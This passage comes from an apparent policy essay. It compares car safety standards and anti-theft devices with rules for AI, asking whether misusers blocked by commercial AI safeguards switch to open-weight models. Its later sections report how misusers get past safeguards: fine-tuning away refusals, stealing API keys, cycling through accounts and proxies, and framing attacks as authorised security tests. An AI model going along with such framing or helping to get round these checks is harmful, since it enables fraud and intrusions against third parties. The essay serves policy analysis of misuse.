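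Credit is hardest to assign for seat belts, which account for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's estimates. The standards put belts in cars, but state laws and campaigns got people to wear them. The cost estimate leaves out most of what those campaigns cost. The total of 860,000 lives saved is best read as an estimate of the combined effect of safer vehicles and greater belt use. The standards alone saved fewer, and how many is less certain than the exact count of 552,174 suggests.

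### The light-truck gap

Many of the early standards did not cover every new vehicle. Pickup trucks, vans and the forerunners of today's sport utility vehicles, which NHTSA groups together as light trucks, were exempt from some and faced weaker versions of others. The original reason was that people used them mainly to carry cargo. GAO and a notice in the Federal Register (1995) give dates that show how long some of the gaps lasted:

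| Requirement | Passenger cars | Light trucks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded interiors | January 1968 | September 1981 | Almost 14 years |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | January 1968 | September 1981 | Almost 14 years |
| Head restraints in front seats | In force from 1969 | Rule issued in September 1989 | About 20 years, before the rule took effect |
| Side doors that resist crushing | January 1973 | September 1993 | Over 20 years |
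| Air bags or automatic belts | Phased in from model year 1987 | Still only a draft proposal in October 1989 | Open at that date |
| Shoulder belts in rear seats | Rule issued in June 1989 | Rule issued in October 1989 | Under five months |

Meanwhile, people were buying more light trucks. An earlier GAO report, *Unwarranted Delays by the Department of Transportation To Improve Light Truck Safety* (Keller, 1978), found that light trucks' share of American makers' sales had grown from 16% in 1971 to 24% in 1976. By 1988, they made up 31% of the market. In the turnover example, if a quarter of the replacement vehicles are exempt and no safer than the old ones, deaths fall by about 1.6% in the first year and 16% after ten years, instead of 2.1% and 21%.

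Keller suggested that the exemptions might be increasing light truck sales. Light trucks faced weaker rules on fuel economy and emissions as well as safety, so makers had a reason to promote them. NHTSA thought customer demand was a more likely explanation, since the vehicles could carry more, go off-road and in some cases run on cheaper leaded petrol. Neither side had data that could separate the two causes, but the safety exemption would matter even if buyers chose exempt vehicles for other features.

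The effect on deaths is harder to establish than the delay. Deaths in light trucks rose by 13% between 1975 and 1976, while deaths in cars rose by 1%, but the number of light trucks on the road also grew. When GAO adjusted for the number of registered vehicles, the difference was small, with 22.5 deaths per 100,000 light trucks in 1987 and 20.9 per 100,000 cars.

Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing standards. Light trucks had about twice the death rate of cars in rollovers but only about half in side impacts, even though the side-door standard covered cars and not light trucks. Differences in weight, height and shape evidently mattered too. Light-truck occupants were also about a third less likely to wear seat belts.

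Estimates for particular devices are more informative. NHTSA compared injuries in cars built before and after the car standards, and predicted that padded interiors would reduce severe and fatal injuries in light trucks by 9.3% and that the steering-column standards would reduce such injuries among drivers by 3.7%. It also estimated that air bags or automatic belts in all light trucks would save 1,200 to 1,500 lives a year, mainly because so few occupants buckled their seat belts themselves. Delaying such a rule by several years could lead to thousands of additional deaths. These forecasts were based largely on cars, but they suggest that leaving a growing class of vehicles out of the standards did substantial harm.

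### Do protected drivers take more risks?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled out the benefits of the standards. Drivers trade safety against other goals, such as getting somewhere sooner, so when a device makes a crash less deadly for them, they drive faster or less carefully. Economists call this offsetting behaviour. Pedestrians and cyclists suffer most, since they face more crashes and safety features such as padded dashboards don't protect them.

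Suppose that 100 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year, and that a new device halves an occupant's chance of dying in a crash. If people drive as before, total deaths fall from 120 to 70. If they have 25% more crashes, about 63 occupants and 25 pedestrians die, so total deaths still fall, to about 88, even though more pedestrians die. Crashes would have to rise by 71% to bring the total back to 120.

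Peltzman thought the offset was virtually complete. He estimated how death rates between 1947 and 1965 had varied with factors such as income, speed, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, then used those estimates to project death rates to 1972 as if there had been no standards. Actual death rates were about as high as projected. The data over time also suggested fewer occupant deaths but more pedestrian deaths, as the theory predicted, although comparisons between states did not show this pattern.

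One weakness of Peltzman's analysis is that he expected too large an improvement. Engineering studies of the time implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Kahane's later figures imply that in 1972 deaths among occupants would have been only about 5% higher, because many cars were old and few people wore belts. GAO also estimated in 1976 that the standards might have saved 28,000 lives through 1974, but Kahane's annual estimates for 1968 to 1974 add up to about 12,500. Much of the improvement that Peltzman could not find had probably not happened yet, regardless of whether drivers were taking more risks.

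NHTSA's method cannot show whether safer cars encourage extra crashes, because it mostly measures who survives once a crash has begun. Kahane points out that when two cars collide head-on, how carefully anyone was driving beforehand hardly affects which driver lives. Comparing the two drivers' survival is therefore a good way to judge a car's structure.

The overall death rate gives a rough check on whether drivers offset the benefits of safer vehicles. Between 1983 and 2012, Kahane's index of vehicle risk fell from 87 to 44. A second index, which captures everything else that affects occupant deaths per mile, fell from 51 to 43. If drivers had fully offset the safer vehicles, their behaviour alone would have roughly doubled the second index. Better roads, better medicine, less drunk driving and changes in who drove would have had to cut it by about 57% to bring it down to 43. A complete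 offset therefore looks unlikely, but these figures can't rule out a partial one, and they leave out pedestrians.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the theory more directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), using data on belt use and deaths in every state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked at the changes in belt use that followed new laws, because people may buckle up more where roads are dangerous, which could skew a simple comparison of places with high and low belt use. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths among occupants. If belted drivers had become more careless, deaths among people outside cars should have risen, but the study found no significant increase.

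They also found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated. One possible reason is offsetting behaviour. Another is that the people who obey a new belt law may already be careful drivers, while the most reckless continue to ignore it.

Evidence on air bags and antilock brakes is less favourable. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering followed individual drivers in Washington State. Cautious drivers were more likely to choose cars with these devices, so the researchers adjusted for that choice. They found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had responded to the added safety by driving faster. They did not measure deaths, which air bags clearly reduce, according to NHTSA.

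Even NHTSA found no significant overall reduction in deaths from antilock brakes. In cars, fatal collisions with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles fell by 13%, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%, according to Kahane's review. The increase could be due to riskier driving, or to drivers swerving off the road because antilock brakes let them steer while braking hard. Offsetting behaviour is more likely with brakes than with stronger door latches, because drivers can feel better brakes on every trip, while a stronger latch makes no difference until a crash.

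Together, the studies support the view that drivers offset part of the benefit of some devices, but not Peltzman's conclusion that they cancelled all of it. His conclusion has the least support for seat belts.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source software project Drupal, proposes car rules as a model for regulating AI in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Governments set standards for carmakers, test drivers separately and license the bars that serve drivers alcohol. Buytaert wants AI rules to likewise set separate duties for those who train a model, host its files, build products on it and use it. He supports open weights, and would block a release only if it made a catastrophe much easier to cause and if blocking it would reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country or channel.

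Whether partial coverage also works for AI as it did for cars depends on several premises.

Most crashes are accidents, so people do not look for an unsafe car in order to crash. Likewise, users have no reason to avoid AI safeguards that protect them from accidental harm, such as harm from bad health advice.

Users may still leave a commercial service for other reasons, as buyers of light trucks did. Open models can be cheaper and more private, and a clumsy filter on the commercial service makes them more appealing. Suppose that safeguards cut accidents on a commercial service by 30%, and that 10% of users then move to an open model with twice the original accident rate. Total accidents fall by 17%. If more than about 23% of users moved, accidents would rise. Displacement can therefore cancel the benefit of a safety rule even when everybody means well, but only if many users move and the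 alternative is much less safe.

Someone who wants to write malware or build a weapon breaks the premise altogether. For that person the missing safeguard is the attraction.

Cars built before a safety standard took effect eventually rust and go to the scrapyard, but published model weights don't wear out, and anyone can copy them. For accidents, this difference matters less than it seems, because harm depends on which models people use, and most people move to better ones. An open model from 2023 can still be on thousands of hard drives in 2026 but give little bad advice because few people use it.

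A model's usefulness for misuse depends on whether it can do the task. An old open model that can write a convincing scam message can still do so after better models are released. Obsolescence helps only with tasks the old model could not do, or where defences have since improved enough to defeat it.

Fleet turnover spread the safety standards because new cars had to meet them. A rule on commercial AI APIs would not cover the new open-weight models that developers keep publishing. These models are more like light trucks, which were once exempt from the standards, than like old cars, because new and better ones come out every year and their share of use can grow. Light trucks outsold cars by more than two to one in the 2019 model year, according to Simons and colleagues' sales figures. If light trucks had still been exempt, the standards would not have applied to most new vehicles.

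**The safeguard stays in place.** A steering column protects drivers without any action on their part, while a seat belt works only if they fasten it. Removing dangerous material from a downloadable model's training data is more like the steering column. Refusal training is more like the belt because users can strip it out, which malicious users have a reason to do and ordinary users seldom do.

Rules on products and their use can fill part of this gap, as seat belt laws did for cars already on the road. *Responsibility follows control* points out that whether an AI agent can delete a file depends on the permissions its builder gives it, and that a good system can require a person's approval or undo the deletion. These protections work just as well in products built on open-weight models. They protect a company's customers, but not the victims of someone who builds a tool without them.

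People who believe that a service filters out bad answers may check its answers less carefully, which could offset some or all of the filter's benefit, as Peltzman argued drivers did with safer cars. The traffic studies don't show how large this effect would be for AI, but they suggest measuring it separately for each safeguard and looking for harm to third parties as well as to users.

The comparison with car safety standards applies well to accidents, careless use and harm to ordinary users, where the main thing to watch is whether users move to models the restrictions don't cover. It applies poorly to deliberate misuse, because the people who matter most choose a model for its lack of safeguards. Car theft is a closer comparison for deliberate misuse, since a thief who cannot start one car can try another.

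## Anti-theft devices and thieves who can choose another car

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its own key. Before immobilisers, thieves could start many cars by hot-wiring them, which means bypassing the ignition lock. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a directive requiring an immobiliser in every new passenger car sold from October 1998. Owners of older cars did not have to add one, so thieves had a reason to look for cars without the device.

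The directive followed a steep rise in car theft in the early 1990s, caused partly by the fall of the Iron Curtain. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) studies its effect in the Netherlands. Carmakers selling there began to comply before the deadline, and the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. By 2010 almost 90% of all Dutch cars had one, compared with about a third in the United States, which had no such rule.

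### The Dutch natural experiment

Van Ours and Vollaard treated the rule as a natural experiment, in which an outside event creates comparison groups much as a researcher would. They could do this because whether a car had an immobiliser depended mainly on when it was built, not on how likely it was to be stolen. Comparing total thefts before and after 1998 would be misleading, because many other things affected car theft in those years. Comparing old cars with new ones is not much better, since a car's age affects how attractive it is to thieves.

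They used national records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008 for 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the BMW 5-series, and calculated theft rates for each model, age and calendar year. They adjusted for differences between models, ages, calendar years and years of manufacture. They could separate the immobiliser's effect from these differences because it became standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, so two cars from the same year could differ in whether they had one. They left out models that makers redesigned at the same time as they made the immobiliser standard. Other protection, such as central locking, spread more slowly and is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in thefts.

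Cars with immobilisers had a much lower theft rate than older cars on the road at the same time. But if thieves switched from new cars to old ones, the old cars' theft rate rose, and the comparison makes immobilisers look more effective than they were. To estimate this displacement, van Ours and Vollaard looked at whether thieves stole older cars more often once newer cars of the same model had immobilisers.

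Their statistical model works with logarithms of theft rates. The 2013 working paper reads the results directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes, so the right-hand column below converts them exactly:

| Comparison | Working paper | Exact conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with the device, against cars before their model had it | 46% fewer thefts | 37% fewer |
| Older cars, once newer ones of the same model had the device | 26% more | 30% more |
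| Cars with the device, against older cars at the same time | 72% fewer | 51% fewer |

The raw averages fit the exact conversion better. Each year thieves took about 3.9 of every 1,000 cars without the device and 1.9 of every 1,000 with it, a 52% lower rate.

The working paper rounds its net figure of 46% to "some 50 percent". The version published in the Economic Journal, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net fall of 40%. Exact conversion from log points would reduce 46% to 37%, which may explain most of the difference, although changes to the data or model could also have contributed.

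### How much theft moved to older cars

Van Ours and Vollaard conclude that roughly a third of the theft risk removed from new cars shifted to older ones, and they call displacement substantial during the first ten years. However, their data are compatible with anything from almost no displacement to about twice the estimate.

That third also compares the risk to one new car with the risk to one old car. The total number of thefts depends on how many of each are on the road. Suppose that both kinds of car start with the same risk, and that the changes are the exact ones in the table:

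| Share of cars with the device | Change in total thefts | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% fewer | 81% |
| 90% | 30% fewer | 9% |
| 100% | 37% fewer | None |

The calculation holds the extra risk to each old car constant, though it probably changed as old cars became scarcer. It suggests that the net fall of about 40% applies once every car has an immobiliser. While many cars still lacked one, total theft would have fallen by less, perhaps much less.

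Some thieves could have switched to other types of vehicle. Van Ours and Vollaard found no evidence of this for motorcycles, whose theft rate had been falling since at least 1995. The decline makes a large shift unlikely, though motorcycle theft might have fallen faster if no thieves had switched.

Even with displacement, the rule cost less than the thefts it prevented. An immobiliser added at most 50 euros to the cost of making a car. At the theft rate before the rule, thieves would have taken about seven of every 100 cars over a working life of 14.5 years. Preventing 46% of those thefts means fitting about 30 cars with the device for each theft prevented, at a cost of up to 1,500 euros. The published article gives a figure of 34 cars, or 1,700 euros. Estimates of what a theft costs society ranged from about 5,000 to 12,000 euros.

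### Which thieves gave up

The immobiliser worked best on cheap cars. Converted exactly to percentages, the working paper's estimates imply that thefts fell by about half among city and economy cars, by a little under 30% among compact and mid-size cars, and by 15% among executive cars such as the Mercedes E-class. The last figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Executive cars, where the estimated effect was smallest, had been about four times as likely to be stolen as city cars.

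Van Ours and Vollaard think this is because different people steal different cars. Police investigators described offenders who took a cheap car from the street for a joyride or to get home after a night out. These offenders tended to give up when hot-wiring stopped working. Professionals who stole cars for resale or parts had more reason to persist, and some stole the keys or towed the car away.

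A rule that requires similar devices in every new car also gives thieves a strong incentive to find a way around them. Thieves took about ten years to find a reliable method, and it required preparation and technical knowledge that most occasional thieves lacked. Over the period of the study, the immobiliser remained about as effective in later cars as in the first cars that had it.

### Hidden trackers protect other people's cars

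Displacement depends on whether thieves can tell which cars are protected. An immobiliser is invisible from outside, but a thief can guess from the age of the car. Dutch number plates make this easier because they follow a sequence. Thieves stole the last cars built without immobilisers less often than other unprotected cars. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that thieves could not tell these cars from the first ones with immobilisers, which looked almost the same, but the researchers lacked the earlier data to confirm this.

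LoJack, an American tracking system, is a clearer case. It is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, with no sticker or other visible sign. When the owner reports a theft, police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. LoJack launched in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the tracker and about 60% of stolen cars overall.

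Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack, a hidden car tracker, was available, while other crime hardly changed. In central cities, every three trackers prevented about one theft a year. Three cars would normally suffer far fewer thefts than that, so most of the benefit went to people who had not bought a tracker. Buyers and their insurers received less than 10% of it.

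This is possible because professional thieves steal many cars. *Lojack*, a set of teaching slides on the research, gives an example. If 3% of cars have a tracker, a workshop that takes apart 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with a tracker, and at 100 cars the chance is 95%. One tracker can lead police to the whole workshop. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack helped police break up 53 such operations.

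After LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. These are before-and-after figures from a period when crime was changing quickly, so LoJack may not have caused all of the declines. The comparison across cities is stronger evidence that hidden protection can also reduce theft of unprotected cars.

### A visible tracker in Mexico

The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where the company that ran LoJack first sold it only to Ford. From 2001 Ford fitted it free to new cars of nine models in four states around Mexico City and Guadalajara. Ford dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. They could also find the same models without trackers in other states.

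Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, compared theft before and after the programme began, using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. The risk to cars with trackers fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year, or 18% of the reduction. In nearby states, within about 320 kilometres, the risk to those models rose by 156%. Changes further away were too small or uncertain to establish.

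Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models. This would make sense if thieves were stealing cars to sell the parts, because a buyer who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from a Nissan. But the estimate for other models in the same four states is so uncertain that thefts of them could have fallen a lot, or risen enough to cancel the benefit to the protected Fords. The 18% figure measures only displacement to the same models in other states, so total leakage could have been higher or lower.

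The result also depends on the method. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), used a longer period and grouped car models differently, and concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of those prevented. In both versions, a publicly known tracker pushed some theft onto other people, which Ayres and Levitt did not find for a hidden tracker.

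After the first year, owners in Mexico had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Thieves could not tell who had paid. The reduction in theft was 51% in a car's first year and 44% in its second, so a protected group kept most of its deterrent effect even after many members lost protection.

### An unprotected target that thieves ignored for years

American carmakers were not required to fit immobilisers, but most did. Hyundai and Kia were slower. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) reports that immobilisers were standard on only 26% of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96% for all other makers combined.

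Before 2020, owners of Hyundais and Kias filed theft claims about as often as other drivers. Then a group of young people posted social media videos showing how easy the cars were to steal. In Minneapolis and Saint Paul, thefts of the two makes rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). Police in Minneapolis linked the stolen cars to five homicides, 36 robberies and 265 crashes in 2022. By the second half of 2023, national theft claims for the two makes were more than 11 times as frequent as in early 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024).

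Some of these thieves would have stolen another car without the videos. The Attorney General's figures for Saint Paul allow a rough estimate of how many. Thefts of Hyundais and Kias there rose by 611% between 2021 and 2022, and their share of all vehicle thefts rose from 5% to 30.5%. For every 100 vehicles that thieves took in 2021, they took about 117 in 2022. Thefts of the two makes rose from 5 to about 36, while thefts of all other makes fell from 95 to about 81. If the whole fall in other thefts came from thieves switching to Hyundais and Kias, switching explains a little under half of the extra thefts of those makes, and the rest were additional thefts.

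Figures from other cities also suggest that the videos led to new thefts. USAFacts' *Car thefts are rising. Is a TikTok challenge to blame?* (2023) reported that thefts of all cars doubled in Chicago and tripled in Dayton, Ohio, between December 2021 and December 2022. Easy targets seem to have attracted people who would not otherwise have stolen a car, the reverse of what happened when Dutch joyriders lost their easy targets.

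In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering a free anti-theft software upgrade. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that cars with the upgrade had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without it, but 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves damaged cars that they then failed to start. Theft claims for cars without the upgrade also fell in 2024. Thieves may have become less sure which cars they could steal, or the fad for stealing these cars may have passed. Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia’s Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) reported that US vehicle thefts fell by 16.6% in 2024 from a record 1.02 million, though better supplies of parts and new cars had also made theft less profitable.

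A group of 35 attorneys general alleged that thieves could often get past the upgrade. In a December 2025 settlement, the companies agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States and to offer a metal ignition protector for the older ones. The companies estimate that the protectors could cost more than $500 million.

### How often crime moves

Researchers have looked for displacement in many crimes besides car theft. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier to commit in particular situations. Crime had moved in 26% of the 574 checks for side effects that these evaluations allowed. In 27%, crime had also fallen among places or targets that the measure did not cover, as it did with LoJack in the United States.

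Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime displaced to other places with the crime prevented. Where crime had moved, the amount was usually smaller than the amount prevented. The 26% figure measures only how often researchers saw displacement, regardless of how much crime moved.

Displacement to other targets was more common than displacement overall. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that, in the review, offenders switched targets in 33% of the checks for it, while unprotected targets benefited in 24%. The overall average is therefore probably too optimistic for a rule that protects some targets and leaves similar ones nearby.

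The Center also says that career criminals, people with an addiction and people who steal for money are more likely to look for another opportunity, especially one that is close by and needs skills they already have, while opportunists are more likely to stop. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, for example, robberies there fell with no sign of an increase in bank robberies.

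Researchers can also miss displacement when offenders move to places without comparable records or to crimes that victims rarely report, such as online fraud.

### Old cars and open-weight models

Critics who expect every blocked user of commercial AI to switch to an open-weight model assume more displacement than researchers usually find for crime. Many Dutch car thieves gave up even though older cars were still parked nearby. People who try to misuse a chatbot on impulse may also give up when blocked, though only evidence about AI users can show how many such people there are.

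One advantage of the immobiliser rule, which a rule on commercial APIs would lack, was that some thieves found older cars a poor substitute. Professionals who sold stolen cars wanted recent ones, and within a few years almost all recent cars had immobilisers. But open-weight models keep improving, so a fraudster who switches to one can still get a recent model.

The other advantage was that unprotected cars ran out as owners scrapped them and thieves stole them. Gonzalez-Navarro assumes in a draft that thieves take the easiest cars first, so each further theft takes more effort. Downloading an open-weight model, however, doesn't reduce the supply for the next person. In the Dutch example, total theft fell substantially only when most cars had the device. If developers keep publishing capable open-weight models, the AI market may never reach a comparable stage.

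LoJack suggests that a provider can deter more misuse by making its monitoring hard to detect. If people planning misuse cannot tell which hosted services monitor for it, some may avoid all of them, including those that run open-weight models without monitoring. This would not deter someone who runs a downloaded copy at home, because they know that nobody is watching. Mexican thieves similarly knew that the same Ford model in the next state had no tracker.

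The Hyundai and Kia thefts show that low displacement may not last. Thieves largely overlooked those cars for about a decade, until someone made the weakness easy to exploit. Similarly, few people might misuse an open-weight model until someone publishes a version with its safeguards removed and simple instructions for running it.

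## Which harmful users switch to open models

For AI, displacement means that someone blocked by a safeguard on a commercial API then attempts the same harm with an open-weight model. It excludes people who were already using open models, because the safeguard didn't cause them to switch. It also excludes people who find a way back into a commercial service by rewording the request, opening another account, stealing a customer's access or trying a different company's API. In the accounting model, people who get back in lower *e*, the share of harm that the rule blocks, and only those who move to the uncovered route add to *d*.

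Many of the misusers whom AI companies described in 2025 and 2026 tried hard to regain access, largely because of what they would have lost by leaving.

### What makes leaving easy or hard

Running an open model takes less skill than it once did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

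Anyone who can install a program can ask an open model a forbidden question, but a long hacking operation is much harder to set up. In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government that AI agents ran largely on their own. Dream wrote that such a system has to be carefully adjusted to the task and to how the agents coordinate, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

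Hardware is a smaller obstacle for short tasks than for long ones. A home computer can run the smaller open models, but most people would have to rent machines to run the largest. They could also pay a company that hosts an open model, but then they would again need an account and a payment method with a provider that could keep records.

Price matters most to people who send thousands of requests, but some criminals avoid paying by using stolen API keys, the codes providers use to identify which customer to bill.

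How much quality a user loses by switching to an open model depends on the task. A modest model can probably write a passable scam message, while hacking into a well-defended network may require the best model available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed. The group could have downloaded a capable open model instead, so it evidently thought the Claude model was enough better to justify the effort.

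Other buyers may not notice that they are using a different model. A second group sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly sent its customers' requests to another model and stole their login details.

A blocked user also has to know that a suitable open model exists. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Finding a capable one without safeguards takes some knowledge or a recommendation, which a single post on a criminal forum could provide to thousands of people.

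Misusers who fear being traced should be more likely to switch to downloaded models, which leave no record with a provider. Some misusers show little sign of this fear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Others fear some providers more than others. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the exposed server of a hacker in Zhuhai, China. The hacker used a third-party proxy to reach Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools but connected to DeepSeek directly.

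### Impulsive users and ready-made services

Switching to an open model is least worthwhile for someone who acts on impulse. The commercial app is already on their phone and answers at once. To use an open model, they have to choose a file, install software and often accept worse answers, for something they may have wanted for only a few minutes. The Dutch joyriders who gave up when hot-wiring stopped working are a reasonable comparison.

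There is little direct evidence about which harmful users switch to open models. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical of misuse. They leave out people who ask one harmful question and give up after a refusal.

Even unskilled people can end up using open models, as they do to make sexual images. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Offenders have strong reasons to avoid commercial services, which may block their requests and report them to the police. The widespread use of open models shows which route offenders prefer, but not how many would have used a commercial service if it had let them.

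People who make fake nude pictures of adults have had an easier option in services like the Telegram bot that Kapoor and colleagues described. Such a bot or paid app can run a modified open model on its own servers, so its customers don't need skill or hardware, or even to know which model they are using. One skilled person can therefore move thousands of unskilled users to an open model.

An app of this kind is also easier to stop than a model download. It has to advertise, collect payments and rent servers, so platforms, banks and the police can interfere with it. If the app is shut down, users who cannot run a model themselves lose their access.

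### Criminal businesses that would rather steal access

A scam centre that leaves a commercial API loses cheap office help as well as a tool for writing scam messages. OpenAI banned a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. It used ChatGPT to write advertisements and messages to victims, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analyse its accounts and compile daily reports on how much money each victim might still hand over. It also ran an automated chatbot on OpenAI's models. Judging by its own messages, which OpenAI could not verify, the network dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day.

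An open model could do most of this work, but someone would have to set it up, connect it to the network's other software and keep it running. As long as opening a new account costs less, a business has reason to do that instead. Anthropic found that the operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts, partly to avoid detection.

Harmful users can also stay on commercial models by stealing access. According to Anthropic, a stolen API key gives a criminal computing power at the victim's expense and hides the criminal's identity, because the provider's records point to the real customer. The criminal can also resell the key. Members of the extortion group ShinyHunters moved to running their own attacks with keys stolen from the companies they broke into, and used one key for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long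 campaign against European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In all these cases, the thieves took the keys from customers and did not break into Anthropic.

These people had strong motives and considerable skill, and they still preferred a closed model with safeguards to an open one without. This is evidence against the view that every serious criminal will switch as soon as a commercial provider tries to block them. But it also means the provider had not really shut them out. If providers get better at spotting stolen keys and repeat customers, they will block more harm, and more of the people responsible will have to switch to an open model or give up. Weak enforcement may partly explain the low displacement seen so far.

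### State-backed groups have the least to lose

A government agency can buy hardware, hire engineers and wait for them to adapt an open model. It also has secrets to protect, so running a model on its own machines has advantages even if no commercial provider has refused its requests.

OpenAI describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement. The user's reports referred to using locally run open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. The user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on influence operations. OpenAI could not confirm the details. The user still returned to ChatGPT to polish status reports.

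In October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal had not stopped the operation, but it is unclear whether another model replaced ChatGPT. The user had supplied the main lines of attack in the first request, and people could have pursued them without AI. The campaign had little success. The videos OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular cartoon on one art site had 108 views.

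In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write software for a state surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's access to Claude for further design work but did not affect the system already in use.

Not every state-backed group that could switch to open models does so. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it, and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants used ChatGPT for more routine work, such as writing code to automate social media logins. For such groups, the quality and convenience of a hosted model can evidently outweigh the risk of being caught.

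### Two attacks that look like switches

The hacker in Zhuhai comes closest to a documented case of switching to an open model. Unit 42 found signs that this person had tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex before running automated attacks with DeepSeek. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 concluded that the Western companies' controls had probably steered the hacker towards the most permissive model.

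The hacker sent the requests to DeepSeek's own API instead of downloading the weights, which DeepSeek publishes, so the company could in principle have logged the requests and closed the account. The hacker had moved from strict providers to a lax one. A rule covering all commercial APIs would have applied to the strict providers and to DeepSeek, if anyone could enforce it in China. The hacker may also have chosen DeepSeek because it needed no proxy in Zhuhai and already powered another of the hacker's tools.

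The switch did not help the hacker in this case. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, DeepSeek looked for vulnerable systems, chose targets and tried to break in, but failed. The confirmed damage, including the theft of data from three organisations, came from attacks that the hacker ran by hand with conventional tools. Unit 42 considers DeepSeek's attempts near misses, since systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to the same attacks.

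The attack on Taiwan is weaker evidence than it seems. Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days in July 2026. Taiwan's digital ministry said the attack came from overseas and combined conventional hacking with AI agents. Outside experts suspect hackers from China, but neither the ministry nor Dream has confirmed this.

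CyberScoop reported that the hackers had used open-source AI models, but it names only Hermes and OpenClaw, which are agent frameworks, programs that let a language model use tools and carry out a series of steps. A framework can be open-source while the model it calls is closed and runs on a company's servers. Dream also found that the attackers got past safety guardrails by presenting the work as an authorised security test. They would not have needed to do this with a model already modified to remove its refusals. The case shows that free software can coordinate a serious attack, but not that the attackers had stopped using commercial APIs.

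OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describe some actors who use open and commercial models together, so the two are not pure substitutes.

### The open-weight paradox

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, has made the most explicit argument that restricting access to AI can backfire. It runs roughly as follows:

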